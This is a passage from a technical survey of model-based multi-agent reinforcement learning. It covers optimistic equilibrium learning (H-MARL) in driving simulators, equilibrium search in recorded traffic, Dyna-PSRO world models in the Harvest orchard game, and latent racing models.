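1. Fit a statistical model of f to all the transitions so far. For any state and joint action, the model gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ.
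2. Use μ and σ to define an optimistic value for each player under every joint policy.
3. Compute a CCE of the game with these optimistic values. This happens entirely inside the model, so it costs no real driving.
4. Draw a joint policy from the CCE, play it for one episode in the real environment, and add the new transitions to the data.

The model in step 1 can be a Gaussian process, which predicts the outcome at a new point from outcomes at similar past points and is less certain the further that point is from the data. For larger problems, it can be an ensemble of neural networks whose disagreement is used as the uncertainty, as in COffeE-PSRO.

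The theory requires a calibrated model, meaning that for some number β, with high probability, the true f lies within βσ of the prediction in every coordinate, for every state, joint action and round. If the model predicts that a car will travel at 10 m/s, with σ = 0.5 m/s and β = 2, the true expected speed must lie between 9 and 11 m/s. Gaussian processes satisfy this condition if f is smooth enough for the chosen kernel, the function that measures how similar two points are. Ensembles have no such guarantee, and Sessa and colleagues rely on separate calibration techniques for them.

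### Every player imagines a different future

Player i's optimistic value for a joint policy π is the highest expected reward that is consistent with the error bars:

UCBᵢ(π) = max over η of E[ Σₕ rᵢ(sₕ, **a**ₕ) ], where sₕ₊₁ = μ(sₕ, **a**ₕ) + β · σ(sₕ, **a**ₕ) · η(sₕ, **a**ₕ) + noise

For every state and joint action, the auxiliary function η returns a number between −1 and 1 for each coordinate of the state. In effect, player i uses η to choose where the next state falls within the error bars. With η = 0 the next state follows the prediction, and with η = −1 the car in the example travels at 9 m/s.

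If the model is calibrated, some choice of η reproduces the true f exactly, so the maximum over η is at least the true value for every joint policy.

Each player has its own η, so the players' optimistic predictions can differ. Suppose two self-driving cars share a road with a human driver, and the model predicts that the human's next speed will be between 9 and 11 m/s. A car planning to pull in ahead of the human assumes 9, while a car planning to slip in behind assumes 11. Both speeds are plausible, but they can't both occur. The optimistic game therefore has no single transition function and isn't a Markov game in the usual sense. It only defines a payoff for each player under each joint policy. As in Nash-VI, the optimistic payoffs need not add up to zero even if the real game is zero-sum. They are also poor forecasts, since each player's payoff assumes that the human will make way for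 it.

### Why the guarantee survives

The proof treats the players one at a time, so it doesn't matter that their imagined worlds disagree. Let P be the CCE of the optimistic game, and let πᵢ′ be any policy that player i might switch to while the others keep following P. Then

Vᵢ(P) = UCBᵢ(P) − gap ≥ UCBᵢ(πᵢ′, P₋ᵢ) − gap ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, P₋ᵢ) − gap

where the gap is UCBᵢ(P) − Vᵢ(P), the amount by which optimism overrates what the players are about to do. The first inequality holds because P is a CCE of the optimistic game, and the second because optimistic values are never too low. So player i can gain at most the gap by deviating.

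The robustness theorem of Subramanian and colleagues requires accurate predictions wherever a deviation might lead. Here, predictions about a deviation can be far off, as long as the truth lies within the error bars. Only the gap along the path of play matters, and each episode provides data about that path.

For example, suppose following the human driver is worth 5 to a car, and the model's estimate for merging ahead is 3, give or take 4. The optimistic value of merging ahead is 7, so the car tries it. If merging is really worth 4, a few attempts might narrow the estimate to 4, give or take 0.8. The optimistic value is then 4.8, so the car goes back to following. If merging is really worth 6, the car keeps merging. A planner that used the estimate of 3 without the optimism would always follow, so it would never collect the data to correct that estimate.

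### Dynamic regret and the size of the bound

Sessa and colleagues measure learning by dynamic regret. For each round, they take the difference between what player i's best response to the others' policies would have earned and what player i earned, then sum these differences over T rounds. Ordinary regret compares the player with one policy fixed for all rounds, which is easier to match. Suppose player 2 in matching pennies alternates between heads and tails while player 1 flips a fair coin. Any fixed policy would also average zero, so player 1's ordinary regret is zero. Its dynamic regret is 1 per round, because the best response would have won every round. Dynamic regret is zero for every player if they play a CCE in every round.

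With high probability, H-MARL keeps each player's dynamic regret below

L · H^1.5 · √(T · I_T)

The term I_T measures how hard the transitions are to learn. It is the largest total of squared uncertainties, σ², that the players could encounter over T episodes. If f is smooth, each observation reduces the uncertainty at nearby points, so the total grows slowly. For a Gaussian process that assumes f is linear, I_T grows with log T. For the squared-exponential kernel, the upper bound on I_T is a power of log T, and the exponent increases with the number of state and action dimensions. If an observation gives no information about other points, I_T grows as fast as T and the average regret need not shrink.

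Setting the average regret to ε shows that the algorithm needs about L²H³·I_T/ε² episodes to find an ε-CCE. Apart from the slow growth of I_T and L, this is the same 1/ε² rate as in finite games. Like Nash-VI, the algorithm returns the policies from the round where the optimistic and pessimistic values were closest. The pessimistic values use the least favourable η.

The factor L is too large for the bound to be useful as a number. L grows exponentially with the horizon H, because a small difference in the state at one step can grow at every later step. It includes the term N^(H/2), which appears in Sessa and colleagues' analysis because there are N players. With two players and the 150 steps of their driving test, that term is 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²².

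The theorem also assumes that small changes in the state cause only small changes in the transitions, rewards, policies and uncertainties. Collision penalties fit this assumption poorly, and so do policies that choose between a few distinct manoeuvres, as in the driving test.

### The driving test

Searching over all functions η is infeasible, so at every simulated step the implementation draws Z values of η, computes the Z possible next states, keeps the one with the highest immediate reward for the player, and continues from there. In the experiments, Z is 5 and β is 1. The sampled value can't exceed the exact optimistic value, but it may fall below the true value, in which case the proof no longer applies. Choosing greedily at each step can also miss delayed benefits, such as when a human driver slows down now and the gap becomes useful only three seconds later. For such cases, Sessa and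 colleagues suggest following Z whole trajectories and picking the best at the end, which takes more samples.

The H-MARL experiments used SMARTS, an open-source driving simulator, and covered two scenes. Each scene had two learning cars and one "human" car controlled by the traffic program SUMO. In the first, a learning car had to merge into the other's lane. In the second, one car turned right at an intersection and the other went straight. Episodes lasted up to 150 steps of 0.1 seconds. The cars could keep lane, slow down, turn left or turn right, and their rewards combined progress with penalties for collisions and harsh driving.

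The learning cars' dynamics were known, so the Gaussian process had to learn only how the human car reacts to the cars around it, starting from two data points. Changes in the human car's position were easy to predict, so optimism was applied only to its next speed. In each round, the two learning cars trained independently in the model using deep Q-networks, a standard single-agent method. A uniform mixture of four late checkpoints served as the CCE.

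The two baselines used the same model. One treated the prediction μ as correct, and the other, Thompson sampling, drew the human car's next state at random from the model's distribution at every step. The figures are averages over all learning rounds.

| | Merge: goals reached | Merge: time | Intersection: goals reached | Intersection: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting the prediction | 72.0% | 8.90 s | 88.8% | 9.22 s |
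| Thompson sampling | 69.9% | 8.87 s | 87.4% | 9.04 s |
| H-MARL | 80.9% | 8.66 s | 91.9% | 9.02 s |

After about 30 rounds, or roughly 3,000 data points from around five minutes of driving, H-MARL did about as well as cars that knew the human car's behaviour in advance. Deep Q-networks that learned directly from the real simulator needed several orders of magnitude more interactions.

Thompson sampling may have done badly because the experiment drew a new sample at every step, and such draws tend to cancel out over 150 steps. The posterior-sampling algorithm of Yueh and colleagues instead draws one game and keeps it for a whole episode, so the player follows a consistent hypothesis.

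Sessa and colleagues also tested whether it helps to train the cars together. They compared jointly trained policies with policies that each car learned alone, with a human-driven car in the other's place. The human car's behaviour was known in this comparison. Over 50 runs, the jointly trained cars ended an average of 56.1 metres from their goals, against 57.5 metres for the separately trained cars. Nearly all of the improvement was for the car whose lane the other was joining. When trained alone, that car often braked and stayed behind the human, while the jointly trained cars more often overtook together.

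The experiment is good evidence that optimism speeds up learning about an unfamiliar driver, at least a simulated one. It provides little evidence about equilibrium, because Sessa and colleagues scored the policies by the cars' average reward and never measured how much either car could gain by deviating. They argue that equilibria of driving games typically have high average rewards, but policies with high average rewards need not be equilibria. It is also unclear whether each car had its own optimistic future in practice, since the implementation kept the speed with the largest reward "for the agents".

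### Later ways of learning the game

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize without Bonus*, avoid separate imagined worlds and don't need error bars, which are hard to construct for neural networks. Their algorithm, VMG, computes an equilibrium of its current model and then refits the model by minimising

(misfit to the data) − α · Σᵢ (player i's best-response value against the others' equilibrium policies)

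In the old model, no player could gain by deviating alone from the equilibrium. The second term favors new models in which some player could, as far as the data allow. The players then play one episode of the equilibrium and, for each player, one episode in which only that player switches to its best response under the new model. A learner with fixed data would need its dataset to already contain these unilateral deviations.

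VMG finds an ε-CCE in about N·d²·H³/ε² episodes, without H-MARL's exponential factor. But it needs a stronger assumption, that the real transitions are a mixture of d known transition functions with unknown weights. In driving, this would mean that a few known driver types account for everyone on the road. With two players, d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 20 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Yang and colleagues ran no experiments.

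Both algorithms restart the game for every episode. Mavroforas and Roosta (2026), in *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions*, study players who learn from one unbroken trajectory in a game that never ends. Their algorithm, GP-MARL, fits a Gaussian process, divides the states and actions into a finite grid, solves the resulting game for an approximate Nash equilibrium, and plays one step before refitting. It uses no optimism. Their bound on the error in player i's value has two parts:

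2M/(1−γ)² · (change in policy) + √2·γM/(1−γ)² · (model error)

M is the largest possible reward, and the change in policy is the total variation distance between the current equilibrium policies and those the algorithm converges to. The first term is large if the solver switches equilibria as the model changes, even if the model is nearly right. With M = 1 and γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.01 allows an error of 2 on a scale from −10 to 10.

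Mavroforas and Roosta measure both errors only within a bounded region of states. This condition appears too weak, because noise can move the game out of the region, and what the players do outside affects the values inside. The argument holds if both errors are small everywhere. They also leave open how to guarantee that either error shrinks. Without a reason to explore, the players may never gather the data needed to learn the model.

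In their small two-player test, the error in the predicted value first fell below 0.05 after 151 or 312 steps, depending on the kernel. Both players shared the same reward, so the test didn't involve conflicting interests.

### Searching recorded traffic for equilibria

Developers test self-driving software in simulated traffic. Most of the simulators imitate recorded drivers, so they reproduce everyday traffic well but do badly on the rare dangerous moments in which the software mostly fails. *Modelling Competitive Behaviors in Autonomous Driving Under Generative World Model* (Qiao, Quan et al., ECCV 2024) treats these moments as equilibria between self-interested drivers.

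The world model learns from Argoverse 2, a public dataset of recorded city traffic. Attention layers combine the road map, each car's recent path and the cars around it. The transition part takes the actions of all cars, so this is a joint-action model. An action is a change in a car's position, so much of the transition consists of adding that change to the car's current position. Most of what the model learns is how people drive. For every car, it predicts several likely movements, each with a probability, and it is trained to match what the recorded driver did.

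The model then stays fixed while the search algorithm, CCE-MASAC, updates the cars' policies. With the other cars' policies held fixed, each car maximises

optimistic reward − η₁ · KL(new policy, imitation policy) − (1/η₂) · KL(new policy, previous policy)

The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. The penalties come from magnetic mirror descent, which approaches an equilibrium in small steps while pulling the players back toward a reference policy, here one that imitates human drivers. The optimistic reward adds a bonus for states that the search has rarely visited. The Bellman update, which estimates a state's value from the next reward and the next state's value, passes that bonus back to earlier states.

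The size of η₁ determines how aggressive the traffic becomes. As with Chen and Zhang's penalty, a weak pull towards the reference lets a car frequently make moves that recorded drivers rarely make, such as cutting in.

The ECCV paper measures success by the CCE-gap, the most that any car could gain by changing its policy alone. Qiao and colleagues tested four scenes kept out of the training data: cars driving on the wrong side, a four-lane intersection, a merge at a T-junction and a crowded intersection. CCE-MASAC had smaller gaps overall than two systems that predict trajectories, another multi-agent learning method, and a version of itself without the bonus and the penalties. The cars hogged lanes, merged aggressively and blocked junctions until none could do better by changing its policy alone. Qiao and colleagues note that the method leaves out safety constraints and cooperation, such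 as one driver letting another in.

The estimate of a car's best response relies on knowledge of the reward design, so the measured gap is only a lower bound. Each car has its own policy, with no shared random signal, so if the true gap were zero, the policies would form a Nash equilibrium as well as a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

The same group ran a larger test with a related algorithm in *TrafficGamer* (Qiao, Quan and colleagues, 2024). They used Argoverse 2 (250,000 scenes of 11 seconds) and Waymo's motion dataset (more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds), and controlled five to seven vehicles in each of 12 scenes, including roundabouts and merges. They couldn't compute exact best responses, so they estimated the gap by training one car further while the others stayed fixed, and by letting it pick the most rewarding of the movements that were likely under the model. TrafficGamer's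 gaps were smaller than the other methods', except for some cars in some scenes.

TrafficGamer also constrains the distance between vehicles. Stricter constraints produced calmer traffic, while looser ones led to congestion. The simulated speeds and distances matched the recordings about as well as the imitation systems did, and better than ordinary multi-agent learning did.

Finding an equilibrium is easier if the driving game is a Markov potential game, meaning roughly that changes in one shared function match what each player gains by changing its policy alone. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) gives conditions under which this holds, so that simple learning methods such as gradient play reach a Nash equilibrium. Its example is a forced highway merge. A learned model could still be wrong about the drivers, though.

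### Correcting the model or freezing it

H-MARL and the traffic simulators both add optimism, but it improves the model only in H-MARL. There, a car that counts on an unlikely reaction from the human driver acts on that expectation, and the model learns from the result. The simulators use a frozen model, so the bonus only makes the search more thorough, and the simulated cars learn nothing new about real drivers however often they visit a strange situation. With fixed data, Cui and Du's results call for pessimism about whatever the data don't cover. In CCE-MASAC and TrafficGamer, the penalty for departing from recorded behaviour provides some of that pessimism.

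TrafficGamer matches recorded speeds and distances, but this doesn't show that its simulated drivers react correctly. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, calls counterfactual validity, meaning that simulated drivers react correctly to events that didn't happen in the data, the most fundamental concern about imitating several drivers at once. If nobody in the recordings cut in with a two-metre gap, the model must extrapolate whether the driver behind would brake. If it wrongly predicts braking, the search will find a false equilibrium of aggressive merging, as in the risky-move game, and the CCE-gap won't reveal the error because the search measures it in the same model.

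An error of this kind does less harm in testing than it would in a car driven by the learned policy, because engineers can inspect a doubtful scene and discard it. Dangerous scenes that the search misses are a bigger problem, since nobody sees them.

An equilibrium may also be the wrong thing to look for. A crash hurts everyone involved, so self-interested drivers with accurate beliefs mostly avoid it, and the searches found congestion and tight merges. At the one-lane bridge, both cars go only about 5% of the time, even in the randomised equilibrium. Many real crashes, however, happen because somebody misjudged or wasn't looking.

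*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) instead trains some of the surrounding vehicles in a learned driving model to act against a fixed planner, the program that steers the self-driving car. It then freezes these vehicles and trains the planner against them. Because it does this for only one round, the planner learns a good reply to one set of opponents, and new opponents trained against the improved planner might find other weaknesses.

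Exploration is dangerous outside a simulator. A car that follows H-MARL assumes that the human driver will do whatever suits the car best within the error bars, and it tests that assumption by driving. Starting from recorded traffic would narrow the error bars before the first real episode, and Sessa and colleagues allow for such data. But H-MARL needs an estimate of where the model has too little data to predict how a driver would react, so that it can decide what to try. The probabilities in the ECCV model don't provide this, because they describe how much recorded drivers vary.

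## A shared orchard: learning a world model while adding strategies

A learner can also get varied data without estimating its own uncertainty, by keeping a growing collection of strategies and having them play one another. Researchers do this to analyse games too large to write down, and a world model can learn from the same matches. Smith and Wellman (2023), in *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, turned this idea into an algorithm, Dyna-PSRO, and tested it mainly on a game in which two players share an orchard.

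### A table of strategies

An empirical game is a table of estimated payoffs between strategies, where a strategy is a policy for the whole game. Researchers fill in each entry by running the strategies against each other many times and averaging the results. This approach suits games that exist only as simulations, whose payoffs can't be written out in advance. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) lists auctions, markets and cyber-security among its uses.

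A table has room for only a few strategies, so the difficulty is choosing them. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), from the 2017 paper by Lanctot and colleagues, builds the list step by step:

1. Play the strategies found so far against each other in the real game and fill in the table.
2. Solve the table, usually for a Nash equilibrium. The solution gives the probability with which each player should use each strategy.
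3. For each player, train a new strategy by reinforcement learning to earn as much as possible against the other players' part of the solution.
4. Add the new strategies to the table and repeat.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the table starts with only "always rock". The best response is "always paper". Once the table has rock and paper, the equilibrium is for both players to choose paper, so the next best response is "always scissors". With all three in the table, each player chooses each move a third of the time at equilibrium. No strategy beats this mix, so the search stops. An algorithm that kept only its latest strategy would return to rock and repeat the cycle.

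In this field, a player's "regret" is the most they could gain by deviating alone, and NashConv is the sum of the players' regrets. If the payoff table contains only rock and paper, both players choosing paper has zero regret within the table, but in the real game each could gain 1 by switching to scissors. Missing strategies can therefore create a false equilibrium even if every payoff in the table is exact.

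The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) describes PSRO as a generalisation of double oracle, a 2003 method that repeatedly solves a payoff table for an equilibrium and adds best responses to that equilibrium. PSRO estimates the payoffs by simulation, accepts approximate best responses, and lets the user choose what counts as a solution.

Filling in the payoff table and training the best responses both require playing the real game. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) count the games needed for four players with ten strategies each. Adding each player's tenth strategy creates 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 new combinations in the table. At 1,000 games per combination, that takes about 3.4 million games, compared with about 10,000 to train a best response. With two players, there are only 19 new combinations, which take 19,000 games. Smith and Wellman focused on training the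 best responses, because in ordinary PSRO this means learning how the game works from scratch for each new strategy.

### One world model for every best response

Dyna-PSRO makes two changes to PSRO:

- It trains one world model on all the play that PSRO generates, including the games that fill in the table and the games that train and test new strategies. The model needs no extra real play.
- It trains each new strategy partly in the real game and partly inside the world model, so that the strategy starts with what earlier ones revealed about the game.

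The world model is a joint-action model, which takes every player's observation and action and predicts every player's next observation and reward. PSRO has all the opponents' policies and can run them inside the model, so the learner doesn't have to guess what the opponents will do in imagined games.

In the first round of PSRO, the new strategies learn only from real games because the model is still untrained. Strategy training then pauses while the model receives a million updates. From the second round on, the model and the strategies train at the same time. Each new strategy trains only on imagined play for its first 10,000 updates. After that, a quarter of its training examples are imagined and the rest are real.

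A model that predicts many steps ahead must use its own earlier predictions as input, so small errors build up. To prepare the model for this, Smith and Wellman start training with true observations as input and gradually replace them with the model's predictions. The actions are always the ones the players took.

Smith and Wellman show that if the best responses and payoffs are exact and the game has a single equilibrium, play under PSRO's solutions eventually visits the same situations as equilibrium play. Data from equilibrium play alone would not be enough, but training a new strategy adds the kind of data that unilateral coverage requires, because one player tries out moves while the others keep to the current solution. The learner is not guaranteed to try every important deviation.

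### The orchard

In Harvest, players walk around a grid and pick apples, each worth a reward of 1. Apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, so picking a patch bare slows its recovery. In Commons Harvest, the version in the Melting Pot suite, a patch that loses its last apple never recovers, according to *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025). A player can also tag a nearby rival to remove them from the game for a while.

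For most of their experiments, Smith and Wellman used a two-player version with episodes of 100 steps. Each player sees only a 10×10 window of the grid and can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, tag, or do nothing.

The players' interests partly agree, because both do better if the orchard survives. They also conflict, because a player who leaves an apple gives up the whole apple but shares the later benefit. Suppose each player stands next to one apple, and each apple left alone leads to 1.5 apples later, which the players share equally. If both leave their apples, each gets 1.5. If both pick, each gets 1. If only one picks, that player gets 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 and the other gets 0.75. Each player therefore does better by picking, whatever the other does, although both get more if neither picks than if both do.

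*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual conditions for such a game, called a sequential social dilemma. Players must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, or when they cooperate and the others exploit them. Defecting must also be tempting, either when few others cooperate ("fear") or when many do ("greed"). The apple example has both, since defecting yields 1 rather than 0.75 in the first case and 1.75 rather than 1.5 in the second.

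Agents rarely solve the dilemma by holding back. *Gossip Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work in which learning agents first explored, then stripped the orchard, and finally learned to tag one another. Tagging left fewer agents picking, so the apples could grow back. Current language models don't hold back either. Guo and colleagues gave teams of five copies of the same model a version of Harvest with hidden reward and regrowth rules. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, and every team eventually exhausted the orchard.

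A world model for Harvest has to predict what happens in a full orchard as well as in a bare one. Competitive players quickly strip the trees, so their games contain little data on full orchards.

### Does varied play make a better model?

Smith and Wellman tested this by training seven world models, each on play from a different subset of the same three strategies. One strategy was random, and the other two were strong strategies found by PSRO. Each model was trained on one million steps of play, divided evenly among the possible pairings of its strategies. They then evaluated the models on all 16 pairings of four strategies, including a PSRO strategy that was not in any model's training data.

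Rewards are rare in Harvest, which makes accuracy misleading. The model trained only on random play predicted "no reward" every time and was right 73% of the time, while the model trained on both strong strategies was right 50% of the time. Smith and Wellman therefore also measured recall, the share of actual rewards that a model predicted. Training on strong play alone gave a recall of 0.26, and adding random play raised it to 0.37. A strong player picks many apples against a random one, which offers no competition, so the data contain more rewards.

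The evidence for better reward predictions is weak. The uncertainty is ±0.07 on the first figure and ±0.11 on the second, so the ranges overlap. Even the better model missed almost two thirds of the rewards. In the published version, *Co-Learning Empirical Games & World Models* (2024), adding random play made no measurable difference to the models' prediction loss on rewards.

It made a large difference to the loss on observations, where lower is better:

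| Strong strategies in the data | Without random play | With random play |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.33 | 1.99 |
| Second | 4.25 | 1.83 |
| Both | 3.76 | 1.45 |

The model trained on all three strategies had the lowest loss, but its top guess was right less often than that of the model trained on the two strong strategies (68% against 83%). Accuracy counts only whether the top guess is right, while the loss heavily penalises giving a very low probability to what happened. The model trained on all three strategies was less confident when it was wrong.

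Most of the improvement came from including random play in the data. Adding a second strong strategy helped much less, whether or not the data included random play. PSRO usually starts from a random strategy and keeps it in the table, so every later strategy plays against it. The experiment is therefore good evidence for keeping weak opponents in the data, but weaker evidence that PSRO's choice of strong strategies matters.

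*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) found a similar benefit from variety in robotics. Generalisation was 50% when a model trained on 500 hours of diverse recordings, compared with 33% when it trained on 500 hours of repetitive ones.

### Practising and searching in the model

The next experiments tested whether a world model makes it cheaper to learn a best response. The opponent was the PSRO strategy that had stayed out of the model's training data. A baseline learned from real play alone. The other learners used the same amount of real play, and combined it with the world model in up to three ways:

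- practice first, in which the learner makes its first 10,000 updates on imagined games;
- continued practice, in which a quarter of the later training examples are imagined;
- search, in which the learner uses the model to predict the next state for three candidate actions and picks the action whose predicted state looks best.

The learner searches only while it collects real training data, so the finished strategy can play without the model. The table gives the return at the end of training (apples picked per episode), averaged over five runs. Smith and Wellman repeated the experiment with a less accurate world model.

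| Learner | Better model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Real play only | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Practice first | 31.2 | 26.1 |
| Search | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| Search, continued practice | 12.4 | 3.6 |
| Search, practice first | 44.1 | 21.0 |
| Search, practice first, continued practice | 44.3 | 33.1 |

Practice in the model helped even though the model was inaccurate over long stretches of play. Its errors built up until the imagined games no longer resembled real ones, so the learner's return in the model differed considerably from its return in the real game. Playing the real game afterwards could correct habits that worked only in the model.

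Search without prior practice did less than half as well as the baseline. To compare actions, the learner estimates how much reward will follow each predicted state. Predicted states differ slightly from real ones, and a learner that has never trained on them may misjudge their value. Smith and Wellman suggest that practice helps because it trains these estimates on the model's own predictions from the start. Continued practice without the initial 10,000 updates was not enough.

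With the less accurate model, combining initial practice with search did no better than real play. Continued practice then raised the return from 21.0 to 33.1, whereas it had made no difference with the more accurate model. These figures are for one opponent in one game, and Smith and Wellman warn against reading much into their size.

### Regret in three games

Smith and Wellman then compared the full algorithm with ordinary PSRO in three games. Two were the two-player Harvest game described above and Melting Pot's Harvest, in which players see images and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The third was Running With Scissors, a long version of rock-paper-scissors in which players walk around collecting rock, paper and scissors items. When one tags the other, the winner depends on the mix of items each has collected.

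Each figure is the sum of the players' regrets, averaged over five runs. An "experience" is a sequence of 20 steps, so 3.2 million experiences are about 64 million steps of play.

| Game | Dyna-PSRO | PSRO at a similar point | PSRO at its best or at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0 after 3.2 million | | 5.45 within 20 million |
| Harvest with images | 0.89 after 5.1 million | 6.42 | 2.50 |
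| Running With Scissors | 0.0020 after 10.6 million | 0.0067 | 0.0035 |

Dyna-PSRO had lower regret in all three games and needed much less real play. The advantage is clearest in the first game, where the model's predictions led to an effective strategy within a few rounds. In Harvest with images, the final uncertainty is ±0.74 for Dyna-PSRO and ±2.24 for PSRO, so PSRO may have nearly caught up. In Running With Scissors, both methods ended with very little regret.

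Regret is zero at bad equilibria as well as good ones, so low regret in Harvest doesn't mean that the orchard did well. Smith and Wellman note that equilibria among self-interested players tend to involve over-harvesting, but they didn't compare how many apples the players picked under each method's solution.

### Regret against the strategies found so far

To calculate regret, Smith and Wellman pooled all the strategies that either method had found in a run and simulated any missing pairings in the real game. A player's regret is the most it could gain by switching to a strategy in the pool. The zero in the first row of the table therefore does not show that Dyna-PSRO found an equilibrium of Harvest, because there could be a better strategy that neither method found.

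The pool contains Dyna-PSRO's strategies and PSRO's. Apart from errors in the estimated payoffs, no strategy in Dyna-PSRO's table can improve on its solution to that table, so its measured regret can come only from strategies that it finds later or that PSRO finds. If PSRO's strategies are weak, they are a poor test of Dyna-PSRO's solution, while PSRO's solutions are tested against the stronger strategies that Dyna-PSRO found. The comparison is good evidence that Dyna-PSRO beat PSRO, but Dyna-PSRO's measured regret of zero is only a lower bound on its real regret. Smith and Wellman list the inaccuracy of this measure among the limits of their work.

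In *Virtual Double Oracle*, Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) distinguish regret within the strategies found so far from regret in the full game. Their algorithm gives each new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been available from the start, instead of resetting all weights to be equal. They prove that exploitability by the strategies already found falls roughly in proportion to √(k/T), where k is the number of strategies and T is the number of learning rounds. The proof requires that adding strategies doesn't disturb the learning too much, and it doesn't cover strategies not yet found.

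A stronger test trains new opponents. To evaluate COffeE-PSRO, Nguyen and Wellman trained new best responses in the real game against its last 20 solutions and added them to the pool. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, trained three new opponents per player in games with continuous movement. Each opponent trained for 100,000 episodes, twice as many as an ordinary best response, and the researchers based the score on the most successful one. In small poker games, they calculated NashConv exactly.

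### Payoffs predicted by the model

A sufficiently accurate world model could replace the payoff table, since playing two strategies inside the model would give an estimate of their payoffs. Smith and Wellman used each of their seven models to predict the table, then measured the error as the square root of the summed squared differences from the real table. Most of the errors were above 100, and several were above 1,000. If an error of 100 were spread evenly over 16 pairings, each payoff would be off by 25 apples, more than the baseline learner's entire return. Dyna-PSRO therefore uses only real games to fill in its table.

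The same model was still useful for training, because a strategy that practises in it goes on to play real games, which can correct what it learned from the model's errors. An error in the payoff table isn't corrected this way and carries over into the solution, so the next best responses train against the wrong mixture.

The model's errors also come partly from its deterministic design, which predicts one outcome for each situation although apples regrow at random. Training the model requires every player's observations. These are available in a simulator that the researchers control, but a real competitor won't normally share what it sees. The experiments measure efficiency only by the amount of real play, so they leave out the time spent generating imagined play, which was slow because the model predicts complete observations. Smith and Wellman suggest using a latent world model to reduce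 the computation.

### Later work

Nguyen and Wellman's COffeE-PSRO is the closest successor. It runs all of PSRO, including the payoff table, inside a model learned from fixed recordings. It builds on *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the real game with one neural network that all players share. That paper's example is a table tennis player who has to prepare for an unfamiliar opponent by watching old matches. Its method is the one that "trusts the model" in the earlier comparison with COffeE-PSRO.

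Predicted payoffs were more usable in COffeE-PSRO's bargaining game than in Harvest, probably because a bargaining game lasts at most ten turns and gives rewards only at the end, so errors have less time to build up than over Harvest's 100 steps. COffeE-PSRO also solves the payoff table cautiously, comparing the highest payoff that any of its networks predicts for a possible deviation with the lowest that any predicts for the current solution. Using this solver instead of the usual one during training reduced regret from 1.64 to 0.88 with 2,000 recorded equilibrium games, and from 3.15 to 1.66 with 2,000 random games.

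Bighashdel and colleagues reduce the amount of real play without building a lasting world model. Ordinary PSRO trains each player's best response in separate games. Their method computes all the best responses from one set of games in which everyone follows the current solution. In the poker experiments, it estimates transitions and rewards from these games, averaging over the opponents' actions, so the estimates apply only to the current solution. The first version worked in tiny Kuhn poker but stopped improving early in the larger Leduc poker, because games in which everyone follows the solution contain little data on what happens when a player deviates.

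The remedy was to make the players deviate on purpose. With probability δ at each decision, a player uses the response it is currently training, and otherwise it follows the solution. With δ = 0.5, the method came close to PSRO's accuracy with half as many training episodes. Random deviations worked best at δ = 0.1, and above 0.4 they were worse than no deviations. Bighashdel and colleagues prove for two-player zero-sum games that the result is within ε + 2Rδ of equilibrium, where R is the range of possible payoffs and ε is the error of the best responses. At δ = 0.5, this bound is at least R, which is the most a player could gain by deviating, so the theorem doesn't explain why the best setting works.

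The savings from Dyna-PSRO depend heavily on the quality of its world model, and Dyna-PSRO still trains a separate best response for each player.

Other research addresses which strategies to add. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) trains several candidates in each round and keeps the one that would leave the collection least exploitable. This measure is harder to compute in general-sum games such as Harvest, and the paper leaves those games to future work. The method of Liu, Liu and colleagues saves time by doing without the full payoff table and keeping a limited number of strategies, replacing a weak one whenever a new one is added. In Dyna-PSRO, similar savings would reduce the world model's training data, because the games that fill in the table also train the model, and a discarded weak strategy may be the one that would have provided data on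 a full orchard.

A payoff table contains no information about what happens during a game, which is why Dyna-PSRO needs a separate world model. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025) keeps part of the game's structure in the empirical game, as a tree that records some of the players' choices and what they learn. Earlier work had shown that even a little of this structure makes the empirical game more accurate and helps find better strategies. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) uses such trees in two general-sum games with hidden information to find equilibria in which every player's choice is sensible given what that player believes, even in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. A payoff table can't be used to check this because it doesn't record those situations.

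## Racing and air hockey: models of both players and models that absorb the opponent

Smith and Wellman suggested replacing their slow world model for Harvest with a latent one. Schwarting, Seyde and colleagues had already built a latent model for two racing cars in *Deep Latent Competition* (2020). It takes both drivers' actions as input. Other researchers give the model only one player's actions and treat the opponent as part of the environment, so that they can use a single-agent system such as Dreamer almost unchanged.

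### Two cars in one latent model

Deep Latent Competition (DLC) extends Dreamer to a two-player racing game. Each driver sees an egocentric, top-down 96×96-pixel image of the track. The track consists of N tiles. The first car to reach a tile earns 1000/N points and the second earns 500/N, and each car loses 0.1 points per time step. The game is not quite zero-sum, because both drivers gain from a fast race. The cars affect each other only when they collide, push or block, so most of the driving is the same as driving alone.

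The world model has three main parts:

- An encoder turns one driver's image into two embeddings, one for that driver's own situation and one that guesses the other driver's.
- A joint transition network predicts the next latent states of both cars from their current states and both actions.
- Decoders reconstruct each driver's image and reward from that driver's latent state.

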